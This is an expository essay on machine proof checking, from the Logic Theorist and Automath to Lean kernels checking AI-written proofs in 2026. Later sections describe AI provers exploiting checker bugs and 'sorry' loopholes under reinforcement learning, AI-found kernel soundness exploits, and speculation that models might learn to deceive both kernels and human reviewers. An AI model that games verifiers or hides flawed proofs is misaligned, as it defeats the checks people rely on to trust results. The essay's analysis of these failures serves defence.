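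Peano Lab reports a recent case of the same failure. A 2026 audit of Lambda Lab, a sibling program, found four bugs that together let it report a proof of Peirce's law, ((p ⊃ q) ⊃ p) ⊃ p, when it had none. The deeper fault was that the program accepted its search component's report of success without independently checking the proof. Peano Lab now passes every finished proof to a separate 234-line checker, and its tests submit forged proofs to that checker. One test submits an object with its own definition of equality, which Python allows, so that it appears equal to any formula. A checker like ours consists mostly of comparisons, so it would accept any proof that could control their results.

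### McCarthy, Abrahams and de Bruijn

Most early work on computers and proof went into finding proofs. *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, by Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk, suggests that checking them may have seemed dull amid the excitement about artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was an exception. In 1961 he called proof checking potentially one of the most interesting and useful applications of computers, and he wanted it for engineering as well as mathematics. In engineering, a computer could check a proof that a program meets its specification. McCarthy (1985), in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, compared debugging a program by trying examples to verifying a theorem by plugging in numbers.

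McCarthy's student Paul Abrahams attempted something harder than our twenty lines do. In *The Proofchecker*, Abrahams (1961) set out to check textbook proofs, where a single step may stand for a dozen applications of the rules. For each step, the program tried to construct a sequence of formal steps, and it kept a record of what it would now be sufficient to prove. By then Abrahams had programmed most of the formal part, but not the heuristics. McCarthy (1981) called the resulting thesis the first paper to describe a program for checking mathematical proofs. According to Harrison and colleagues, Abrahams hardly succeeded with textbook proofs, though the program did prove a number of theorems from *Principia*. It also let users define new rules as shorthand for sequences of old ones, much as chaining is shorthand for a substitution and two detachments. Testing formal steps is routine once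 they exist, but the Proofchecker largely failed at translating a mathematician's sentences into formal steps, and anyone checking a language model's prose has to do the same kind of translation.

The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn left that translation to people. In 1967 and 1968 he developed the Automath system, whose language let a person write out mathematics in enough detail for a machine to check. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, he compares a program that finds proofs to a professor, who does the harder work but can choose the topics, and a checker to a student, who has the easier job but must understand whatever is presented.

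Automath gives every expression a type, as in "3 is a natural number", and treats proofs the same way, as in "*u* is a proof of *b*". In de Bruijn's example, a theorem states that if *x* is a real number and p(x) > 3, then q(x) < 5. To apply it to *a* + *b*, the user has to supply the expression *a* + *b* and a reference to a proof that p(a + b) > 3. The machine handles both by checking types, confirming that the first is a real number and the second is a proof of p(a + b) > 3. It then has a proof that q(a + b) < 5. Detachment works similarly. Given a proof *u* of *b* and a proof *v* of "*b* implies *c*", the expression modpon(b, c, u, v) is a proof of *c*.

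In the 1970s de Bruijn's colleague L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated all of Edmund Landau's textbook *Grundlagen der Analysis* into Automath, following it in every detail, and a computer checked the entire translation. De Bruijn recalls problems with the computer's memory but never with its speed.

A proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after the creator of Automath, if a small independent program can check its proofs. Someone who doubts a result can then write or choose their own checker. They have to trust that checker and the rules of the logic, but they don't have to trust the supplied proof at all, as Paulson (2022) points out in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*.

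### Keeping the proof or protecting the theorem

To meet the criterion, a system has to keep the proof. Line 5 of the proof of 2.17, for instance, could go into a file as

detach(substitute(theorem 2.06; p, ~~p, q), substitute(theorem 2.12; p))

A proof object records every rule used in a proof and what it was applied to. It leaves out the intermediate formulas, which a checker can work out for itself. For a large body of proofs, these records take up a lot of memory. In 1972 they were filling the memory of Robin Milner's proof checker at Stanford. Dozens of researchers shared the machine it ran on, which could address little more than a megabyte.

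For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner found a way to throw the steps away. The programming language ML, which Milner designed for the purpose, lets a programmer define a type of data that only a few named functions can create. For the Logic Theorist's system, the definition would look like this:

```
type Theorem, which holds one formula and has no other constructors:
    from_library(k)   gives entry k as a Theorem
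    substitute(S, t)  gives t with the changes in S
    replace(w, t)     gives t with the part at w rewritten
    detach(t, u)      if t is (u ⊃ F), gives F; otherwise fails
```

These functions are the kernel. The rest of the prover may be large and full of bugs, but it can get a Theorem only by calling them. If it calls detach on lines 4 and 3 of the proof of 2.17, the call fails. If it calls detach on lines 4 and 2, it gets line 5 as a Theorem and can then discard the first four lines unless it needs them again. In a passage that Paulson quotes, Mike Gordon, who worked on LCF with Milner, compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who erases the earlier parts of a proof to make room for the rest.

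Both designs separate proof search from the inference rules, but neither helps if the rules themselves are wrong. With a proof object, a sceptic can examine the proof without ever having seen the prover. An LCF theorem comes with no such object, so the sceptic has to either trust the kernel and the language that protects it, or obtain the user's instructions to the prover and run everything again. An auditor who arrives after the proof is finished would clearly prefer the proof object.

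People who build these systems disagree about whether storing proofs is worth the space. De Bruijn did not much like programs that report success and put the proof "in the garbage", and thought them slightly against the ethical principles of the enterprise. Paulson (2025), in *Why don't you use dependent types?*, calls proof objects completely unnecessary and a huge waste of space. But a separate system can still recheck work done in provers that descend from LCF. Al Wardani, Chaudhuri and Miller, in *About Trust and Proof*, describe Dedukti, a small system that can recheck large parts of the libraries of other provers, including two LCF descendants, HOL and Isabelle.

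The trusted part of a proof checker has to be small enough for somebody to read. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, repeats a remark by J Moore about NQTHM, a prover that Moore helped write. For years, anyone who wanted to believe everything NQTHM had checked would have done better to read all the proofs than to read the program, because the program was longer. Pollack's remedy is to let complicated tools find the proof and then recheck it with a simple program that the reader has studied. Running that program on several kinds of computer guards against faults in the machines, but not against errors in the program itself. Even careful checkers have contained errors, as Al Wardani and colleagues note, so a second checker by a different author is a good idea.

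### Certificates from untrusted programs

Other kinds of program can also produce evidence for their answers. A satisfiability solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of formulas. If it finds them, they are easy to check. If it reports that there are none, it can write a log of new facts, and a checker confirms each one by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction. For example, given the four formulas p ∨ q, p ∨ ~q, ~p ∨ q and ~p ∨ ~q, the solver logs the single fact p. The checker assumes that p is false. The first formula then makes q true and the second makes it false, so p must be true. But with p true, the third formula makes q true and the fourth makes it false, so no assignment works. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found p. For hard problems the log may be very long, and Al Wardani and colleagues mention that checking one often requires careful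 memory management.

Proof-carrying code applies the idea to software from suppliers the recipient has no reason to trust. The supplier sends a program with a formal proof that it is safe to run, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The recipient's software first goes through the code and lists the conditions that safety requires. If the program reads from a table with ten entries, numbered 0 to 9, one condition is that the entry number is between 0 and 9 at every read. The proof has to establish these conditions. Because the recipient works them out from the code it received, a supplier can't substitute easier ones, and if someone alters the program on the way, the proof must still establish the conditions for the altered version. The check doesn't show whether the program does its job, so a program that always reads the wrong entry would pass as long as that entry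 is one of the ten.

### Time, length and readability

Our checker goes through a proof once, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of symbols, not the number of lines. If we start with A ⊃ A and substitute A ∨ A for A thirty times, the last line has more than two billion letters. Definitions and lemmas keep real proofs from growing like this, and de Bruijn thought checking would never be feasible without them. The choice of argument also affects a proof's length. In Pollack's example, the Ackermann function grows so fast that nobody could prove ack(100) − ack(100) = 0 by calculating ack(100), but it is trivial to prove that n − n = 0 for every n and then substitute ack(100) for n.

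McCarthy had expected proofs for computers to be shorter than ordinary ones, because a computer would do more work on each step than a human reader is willing to. His own group found the opposite. McCarthy (1975), in *Formal Reasoning*, estimated that checkable proofs of moderately difficult theorems were about ten times as long as the textbook versions. De Bruijn estimated 10 or 20 times for Automath and added that the ratio stayed constant as the book went on.

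Wiedijk, in *The De Bruijn Factor*, measured the ratio for three texts by comparing file sizes, then compared them again after compression to reduce the effect of long names and blank spaces. Two of the translations are in Mizar, a later language that is closer to ordinary mathematical writing:

| Text | Formal language | Ratio of file sizes | Ratio after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landau's textbook | Automath | 3.9 | 3.7 |
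| Section of a paper on finite topology | Mizar | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Four pages of a handbook on continuous lattices | Mizar | 6.7 | 4.1 |

The figures come from only three texts, and one of them, Landau's book, was unusually detailed to begin with. They also measure only what people typed, and the full proof object can be far longer when the prover fills in small steps itself.

Nobody would want to read a fully formal proof from end to end. Mahboubi (2016), in *Machine-checked mathematics*, observes that expanding an argument down to its logical foundations is tedious and doesn't help anyone understand it. Sometimes no readable argument ever existed. De Bruijn imagined a computer search establishing that a puzzle has 24,103 solutions. One machine could turn the search into a formal proof and another could check it, possibly without any human ever reading it. This didn't worry him much, because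 a doubter could still pick out any detail and check it.

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem gradually, as colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use it, whereas they can accept a machine-checked proof only on faith. Pollack replies that colleagues can examine the checker instead, and can recheck the proof with checkers of their own. That seems right for verifying the steps, but it gives colleagues confidence that a theorem holds without explaining why.

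Readers must also find out for themselves which theorem was proved. They can skip the proof, but not the final statement, its assumptions or any definition it uses, because no checker can tell whether these mean what the author intended. Freer and Subramanian (2026) call this specification risk in *Lean*, lecture notes on a widely used proof assistant. Paulson therefore wants the version that people write to be readable as well, with its intermediate statements spelled out. If a definition is wrong, the proof often goes differently than a mathematician would expect, and a reader may notice.

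## Language models that write proofs for a kernel to check

A language model can write its proof in the formal language of a proof assistant instead of English. The kernel then checks the proof as it would check one from a person or the Logic Theorist, so nobody has to trust the model or follow its reasoning. Most of this work uses Lean. According to a June 2026 presentation by Lean's developers, Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, contains more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors.

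### From Lean code to a verdict

Theorem 2.45, which took the Logic Theorist 12 minutes, needs three lines in Lean:

```
theorem two_45 (p q : Prop) (h : ¬(p ∨ q)) : ¬p := by
  intro hp
  exact h (Or.inl hp)
```

The first line states the theorem. Given propositions p and q, and a proof h that "p or q" is false, p is false. The other two lines are the proof. Suppose p has a proof, hp. Then Or.inl hp is a proof of "p or q", which contradicts h, so p is false.

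"Intro" and "exact" are tactics, small programs that build proofs. Here they build the proof object fun hp => h (Or.inl hp), and the kernel checks only that object. Bugs in tactics therefore don't threaten soundness, according to the Lean manual. Lean also meets the de Bruijn criterion, since an independent program can recheck the same object.

Suppose a model needs Or.inl but writes Or.inr, which builds "p or q" from a proof of q. Lean rejects the line and reports that hp proves p where a proof of q is needed. The software running the model adds this message to the next prompt, and the model tries again. It may write pages of English before each attempt, but none of that reaches the kernel, so the verdict would be the same even if the English contained mistakes or described a different proof.

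Some systems don't use the error messages. In Vamshi and Yang (2026), *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, a model proposes intermediate goals in English, and a prover writes several complete Lean proofs for each. The share that compile, together with a critic model's score, determines which plan the system develops next. With 256 attempts per problem (four rounds of four plans, with sixteen proofs each), a small prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, solved 87.1% of MiniF2F, a set of competition problems. A competing system that returns error messages solved 86.2% with the same prover and 260 attempts. On 659 problems from the Putnam competition, the new method solved 26 with 32 attempts per problem, while the same number of independent attempts solved 18.

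In *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, Kang and Kim (2026) formalize what a loop like this can establish. Let R(a, w) mean that w is a proof of statement a, a relation that a program can decide in finitely many steps. A model proposes candidates w₁, w₂ and so on, up to some budget, and a checker tests R(a, w) for each. If one passes, a is provable, whatever the model is like.

If all the attempts fail, we can't conclude that the statement is unprovable. Kang and Kim show that, in any theory where no procedure can sort the provable statements from the rest, such a loop gives up on infinitely many provable statements, however good the model is. A failed run is therefore as uninformative as the Logic Theorist's failure on 2.31.

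### Millions of lines

A kernel can also check proofs that a referee would otherwise have to check. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes an online collaboration to find out which of 4,694 simple laws about a single operation, written ◇, imply which others. For example, let x ◇ y be the winner when x plays y at rock, paper, scissors, with ties going to the shared choice. Then the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, always holds. But (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock, so the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law.

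The participants answered all 22,028,942 of these questions between September 2024 and April 2025, with much help from conventional theorem provers, and Lean checked every answer. Most answers followed from others. Of the roughly 8.2 million true implications, only 10,657 needed a direct proof. One refutation, however, took months to find and formalize, and ran to just over 4,000 lines. Earlier online collaborations had human moderators to review contributions, which Bolan and colleagues say would not have scaled to millions of statements.

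Language models now produce far longer proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. The proof has over 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, by the count of de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. (Leonardo de Moura created Lean.)

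In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, completed the formalization in 24 days. The work also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

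Both teams could start from a proof that mathematicians already accepted. OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, also released in October, was new, but it came with a Lean proof, so researchers could accept the result before they understood the argument. They posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

The same month, OpenAI published a catalogue of manuscripts from a model that it had given roughly 4,000 problems. Kang and Kim report 719 manuscripts as of 9 October, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI warns in its notes that some of the results without a formal version could have issues. Readers have to judge the manuscripts that lack one by following the argument.

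Nobody is going to read 13 million lines of proof. J Moore's remark that it would be better to read all the proofs than the prover no longer applies, because the kernel is now much shorter than the proofs. Anyone who relies on the kernel instead needs to know exactly what its acceptance of a proof establishes.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A person or, increasingly, a language model has to write the formal statement that the kernel checks the proof against, and subtle mistakes are easy to make. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0 because there are no negative numbers. The claim that n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n therefore looks true but is false, because the left side is 1 when n = 0. Lean also defines 2/0 as 0.

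Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such defects in five sets of Lean problems used to test provers. Their automatic checks of 13 versions of these sets, about 10,000 problems in all, produced 4,833 findings. Many are only warnings, such as a division with no stated guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. For 398 findings the program certified the defect, for instance by giving a counterexample to the supposed theorem or showing that its hypotheses contradict each other.

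Neither number is an error rate. Seven of the 13 versions are variants of MiniF2F, so the same problem can count several times. ProverBench has 325 problems but accounts for 208 of the certified defects, and the checks flagged 199 uses of an axiom or a placeholder there. FormalMath is perhaps a better guide, with 141 certified defects in 5,560 problems, or about one for every forty. Even that count omits provable statements that differ in meaning from the original problem, because these checks can't detect them.

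One ProverBench problem, about whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, was wrong before anyone formalized it. With u standing for y − 2x, the problem gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. For n = 1 this makes x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5, and the two sides of the equation are 28 and 40. The correct formula swaps x and u, which gives x = 1 and y = 4 and makes both sides 16. The Lean version repeats the mistake and omits the definition of u.

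In an early version of a CombiBench problem, the hypotheses required that no number smaller than N be a period of a certain sequence. Shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero counts as a period and the hypotheses can never all hold. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a model could prove the formal statement without solving the intended problem.

Defects like these can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 problems with certified defects. Neither solved any, because the statements were unprovable. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. On ProofNet, where some statements had been too weak, corrections lowered the pass rates. The researchers also describe how Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, resolved a formal version of one of Paul Erdős's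 problems that was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

Language models can help look for mismatches, but they raise many false alarms, so a person still has to make the final decision. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

How hard a formal statement is to check depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only whole numbers, addition and powers, so most readers could check a formal version in a few minutes. A formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups has to include definitions of several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and an error in any of these definitions would change the theorem.

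Even when the formal statement is correct, the kernel does not check the model's written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks called autoformalization. In one, the theorem already has a faithful Lean statement, and the system succeeds if it produces any proof that Lean accepts. In the other, the system must translate an entire text, including the argument, without changing its meaning. A system doing the first task can repair or replace a bad argument.

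Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem it states, but Lean's acceptance of it is no evidence that the written argument is valid.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will halt, a problem no program can solve. No translator can therefore be guaranteed to be faithful on every possible text. A mathematician can still compare one theorem with its formal version, but an auditor of a reasoning trace would need to compare a whole argument, which takes much longer.

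### A file that compiles without a proof

Lean lets authors write "sorry" where a proof should go, so they can work on the rest of a file first. The file compiles with a warning, and Lean records that the theorem depends on an axiom called sorryAx, which can be used to prove any statement. A common way to score a prover is to compile its answer and scan the text for the word "sorry".

In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug in one tactic could let a file compile without the warning even though no theorem had passed the kernel in the ordinary way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on the bug.

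Vamshi and Yang found more false successes when they listed the axioms behind every compiled proof. On the Putnam problems, with 32 attempts each, the 7-billion-parameter version of the model had 4 false successes from independent attempts and 11 from their search method. With 128 attempts, it had 8 and 19. They don't attribute the difference to the search method, and the counts don't show that the model knew it was cheating. Training that rewards any answer that compiles will make those answers more common, whether or not they contain a proof.

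The tactic bug had bypassed the kernel, so this was not a kernel failure. The remedy is to use Lean to list the axioms a theorem depends on, then reject any that shouldn't be there.

The same list exposes a short fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, explains how it works. Lean has a tactic that settles calculations by running compiled code. This is fast, but the proof then depends on the compiler as well as the kernel. One of Lean's text-handling functions gave one result by its logical definition and another when compiled. The company derived Fermat's theorem from that contradiction, and Lean's editor marked the proof with its usual blue ticks.

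The axiom list for this proof has Lean's three standard entries and a fourth that records the use of compiled code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report. They removed the remaining disagreement between the two definitions within five days.

A program called comparator automates these precautions. It runs the submitted code in a sandbox, exports the resulting definitions and proof objects as plain data, and checks that the exported theorem matches the one stated in a trusted file and that the proof uses only a conservative set of axioms. The untrusted code never runs alongside the final check. In December 2025, Rute (2025) told users of Lean's forum that comparator was "at best, in beta". By the following summer, the Lean project was recommending it for proofs from sources that might be dishonest.

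### Bugs in the kernel

A kernel with a bug can accept a wrong proof, even one that states the right theorem and uses only standard axioms. People who look for such bugs try to prove False, a statement that should have no proof. A kernel that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept any theorem.

In March 2026 a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly known as Coq, and none in Lean's official kernel. That was encouraging for Lean, but Kang and Kim's distinction shows why it could not settle whether the kernel has an exploitable bug. The claim that a kernel has no such bug covers every possible input, so one bad proof would refute it, but no number of failed attacks can prove it. A stronger model might still find a proof of False in Lean.

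Four months later, on 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians believe the conjecture is true. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

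De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug, and Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs a few days earlier. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of Nanoda's bug.

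On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour and released the fix that day. According to Lean's release notes for 4.32.2 (2026), the bug got past even comparator, which had protected users from another kernel bug the week before.

De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. That logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory is consistent together with the assumption that infinitely many very large sets exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) credits this result to Werner and Carneiro, and shows that Lean's logic and this extended set theory also prove the same statements of second-order arithmetic. But a reader relies on a program that is supposed to implement the logic, and July's bugs were in the program.

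More followed, as Lean's notes for each release show:

| Release | Date in 2026 | Kernel faults | Could they get past comparator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | 22 July | One bug, found by Patrick Hulin with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
| 4.32.2 | 28 July | The Collatz bug | Yes |
| 4.33.0 | 10 August | Three more soundness bugs and a possible fourth | One could |
| 4.33.1 | 21 August | Two logical errors, plus faults in memory handling and arithmetic | Not stated |
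| 4.34.0 | 14 September | Three soundness issues, found by adversarial testing with AI | Not stated |

The rows overlap because Lean's notes for 4.33.0 (2026) repeat the two July fixes. The three issues in Lean's notes for 4.34.0 (2026) may also include some of August's. Many of the bugs are hard to trigger by accident. According to Lean's notes for 4.32.1 (2026), triggering the first required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could have cheated in cruder ways.

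That would be reassuring if provers were merely unreliable. The Logic Theorist made mistakes, but it didn't look for faults in whoever checked its proofs. Rewarding a model for passing a test rewards any way of passing it, and the model may find one that works only because the test is faulty. Kang and Kim's guarantee covers R as the logic defines it, but the program that rewards the model in training may differ from R in a few places.

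### More kernels, or smaller ones

Two days after the Collatz fix, Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argued that a second kernel offers little protection. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and nanoda had now missed one too. He compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work either when the first one breaks down.

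In his March account of the track record, de Moura had cited a counterexample from 2022, and he gave more in his postmortem of 1 August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every mistake the system found. These deliberate tests show that a second kernel can catch errors the first one misses, but not how often one has done so in ordinary mathematical work.

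The August results were mixed. According to Lean's notes for 4.33.1 (2026), nanoda also accepted the bad proof behind one of the two logical errors. An OpenAI agent wrote two exploits for the other error, and nanoda rejected both. The memory fault didn't affect nanoda because it doesn't use Lean's runtime system, the support code for every Lean program.

A second kernel helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. The kernel lean4lean handles type definitions with a port of the official code, and it also had the Collatz bug. Lean's developers now keep a public collection of tests, the Kernel Arena, where anyone can submit a kernel. Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* lists results for 18 programs on a bad proof that official versions up to 4.33.0 accepted. Fourteen reject it, including the current official kernel, two accept it, and two give neither verdict. Of the two that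 accept it, one is an old official version and the other, judging by its name, only reads the file. Several programs' names suggest that they descend from nanoda, so the 14 rejections are not all independent.

Checking a result in a different proof assistant gives more independence. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, crediting Claude Fable with work that led to it. Under the conjecture, a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the map in Isabelle, and Lean versions appeared the same day. A single bug in Lean could not explain both results. Using a second proof assistant is much easier for one explicit map than for 13 million lines.

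By October, de Moura had announced a Lean command that rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, assuming the underlying set theory is. This proof covers every possible input, which testing cannot do. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. This is slightly circular, because a bug in the official kernel could in principle have made it accept an invalid proof.

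A faulty compiler or runtime could also make Con-leche go wrong. To guard against that, the developers used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation matches the original algorithm. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads. But the external kernels can't yet handle the largest developments, one of which has over 50 million lines, and de Moura calls scalability a major concern.

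Paulson would prefer a smaller kernel. Lean's has built-in rules for defining new types, and he repeats a rumour that the Collatz bug was in those rules, which de Moura's postmortem supports. Isabelle and the HOL provers derive such definitions from a few basic principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in a derivation can't produce a contradiction. Paulson admits that the derivations are laborious and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs of its own. For maximum assurance he recommends Candle, a verified version of the small prover HOL Light.

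The summer's bugs give his view a good deal of support, since several involved type definitions. But a smaller set of rules would not have prevented the memory fault or the errors in a calculation library. De Moura says work on simpler kernels for Lean has also begun.

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, formal-methods specialists Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass comparator and then withstand at least 48 hours of scrutiny from experienced Lean programmers. Max expects it will. He argues that laboratories will train models on Lean because it gives a clear reward, and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. A model that learned to beat both the kernel and the people watching it might be good at deceiving people in general.

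Thomas also expects more soundness bugs and AI systems that exploit them, but he thinks experts would notice. The exported proof is data, so they can inspect it with any number of tools without running the attacker's code. Bad proofs also tend to look odd when examined another way. For instance, if someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean source, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Thomas's confidence is limited because models can now produce 100 million lines, and a small trick is easier to hide in a large file. He also concedes that he has said little about errors in the theorem's formal statement, where extra kernels don't help.

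## Translating prose steps into logic and testing them with a solver

Models write most of their reasoning in ordinary prose, which no kernel can check. Several research groups therefore have a language model translate each step into logic, then pass the result to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical formulas can all be true together. Researchers call this translation autoformalization, as they do for theorems. Abrahams tried something similar with textbook proofs in the early 1960s and largely failed. A language model nearly always produces a translation, so the harder problem now is telling whether the translation is good.

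### How VeriCoT checks a trace

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a system that checks a finished trace one step at a time. VeriCoT keeps a store of accepted formulas, which is empty at first. It handles each new step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If it lacks the vocabulary, it can declare new terms and try again, up to three times. If that fails, VeriCoT marks the step "untranslatable".
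2. The solver tests whether the formula conflicts with the store. If so, VeriCoT marks it "contradiction".
3. The solver tests whether the formula follows from the store. If so, VeriCoT adds it to the store.
4. If the formula neither conflicts nor follows, a language model proposes missing premises from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them and discards any that conflict with the store. If the step follows from the rest, VeriCoT adds both the premises and the step to the store. Otherwise it marks the step "ungrounded".
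5. Optionally, a language model judges the premises. It decides whether the source supports them or, for common sense, whether they are acceptable.

A trace passes only if every step does.

The solver, Z3, runs both tests by searching for values that make a set of formulas all true. To test whether a formula follows from the store, it adds the formula's negation to the store. If no such values exist, the formula must be true whenever the store is. To test whether the formula conflicts with the store, it adds the formula itself, and the two conflict if no such values exist.

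### Is Charlie eligible?

In Feng and colleagues' example, a user asks whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob. According to a document, children qualify if they are under 21 and live with their parent. The trace has four steps, which become these formulas:

1. birthYear(Charlie) = 2005, LivesWith(Charlie, Bob) and Parent(Bob, Charlie)
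2. age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18
3. For every x, if age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 and x lives with a parent, then Qualifies(x)
4. Qualifies(Charlie)

Step 1 can't follow from an empty store, so the model takes a premise from the question. That premise has the same formula as the step.

Step 2 doesn't follow either, because nothing in the store connects ages with birth years. The model then adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. With that premise, the step follows, since 2023 − 2005 = 18.

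For step 3, the model translates the document's rule, which uses "under 21" where the step uses "18 or younger". Anyone 18 or younger is under 21, so the step follows from the rule. Step 4 then follows from the store without any new premise.

Feng and colleagues write that if step 2 had said that Charlie is at most 15, VeriCoT would report an inconsistency, because the premise about ages contradicts the step. The formulas they print don't produce that contradiction. The premise sets only an upper limit of 18, so an age of 14 would satisfy both the premise and the step, while 17 would satisfy only the premise. The solver would therefore show that the step neither conflicts with the store nor follows from it, and VeriCoT would prompt the model for another premise. To get a contradiction, the store would also need a lower limit, for instance that a person's age is at least the current year minus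 their birth year, minus one, which would make Charlie at least 17.

If the model found no suitable premise, VeriCoT would still reject the step as ungrounded. But the model could propose "Charlie is at most 15" as the premise, and it would pass the solver's tests because it is consistent with the store and the step follows from it trivially. The model could supply a premise like this for any step that doesn't conflict with the store. Such premises are kept out only if the model doesn't propose them or the judge rejects them.

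The formula in the example also leaves out a small detail from step 4 of the trace, the year 2023 in which Charlie qualifies. If the conclusion of a trace were that Charlie qualifies in 2027, when he will be 21 or 22, and the translator left out the year again, the solver would accept the same formula.

### VeriCoT's results

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three sets of questions. ProofWriter has puzzles with invented facts and rules, such as "if something is big then it visits the rabbit". BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA has questions about US tax law. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, did the work that needed a language model. The pass rate is the share of traces that VeriCoT accepted in full, and precision is the share of accepted traces that had a correct final answer.

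| Test set | Pass rate | Precision | Accuracy on all traces | Pass rate without generated premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 3.3% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 2.9% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 0.6% |

Precision is higher than overall accuracy on all three sets, but only the ProofWriter difference is convincing. VeriCoT accepted about 180 of the 400 ProofWriter traces, and roughly 33 more of them had right answers than would be expected from the overall accuracy. The excess was only two or three answers among about 86 accepted traces on BioASQ, and about four among about 56 on SARA.

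A rejection is even weaker evidence about whether the answer is correct. The same figures imply that the rejected traces had correct answers 61% of the time on ProofWriter, 80% on BioASQ and 79% on SARA. Discarding every rejected SARA trace would remove 85% of the traces, most of them with correct answers.

Precision also doesn't directly measure whether the steps are valid, since a trace can reach the right answer by invalid reasoning, as in Puduppully and colleagues' word problems.

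### Premises on demand

The last column of the table suggests that most of VeriCoT's acceptances depend on premises that a language model supplied. Without those premises, only about two of the 367 SARA traces pass. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the premises, because the version without them also uses a different checking procedure. That procedure requires inferences to follow from earlier steps, while other steps only have to be consistent with earlier ones.

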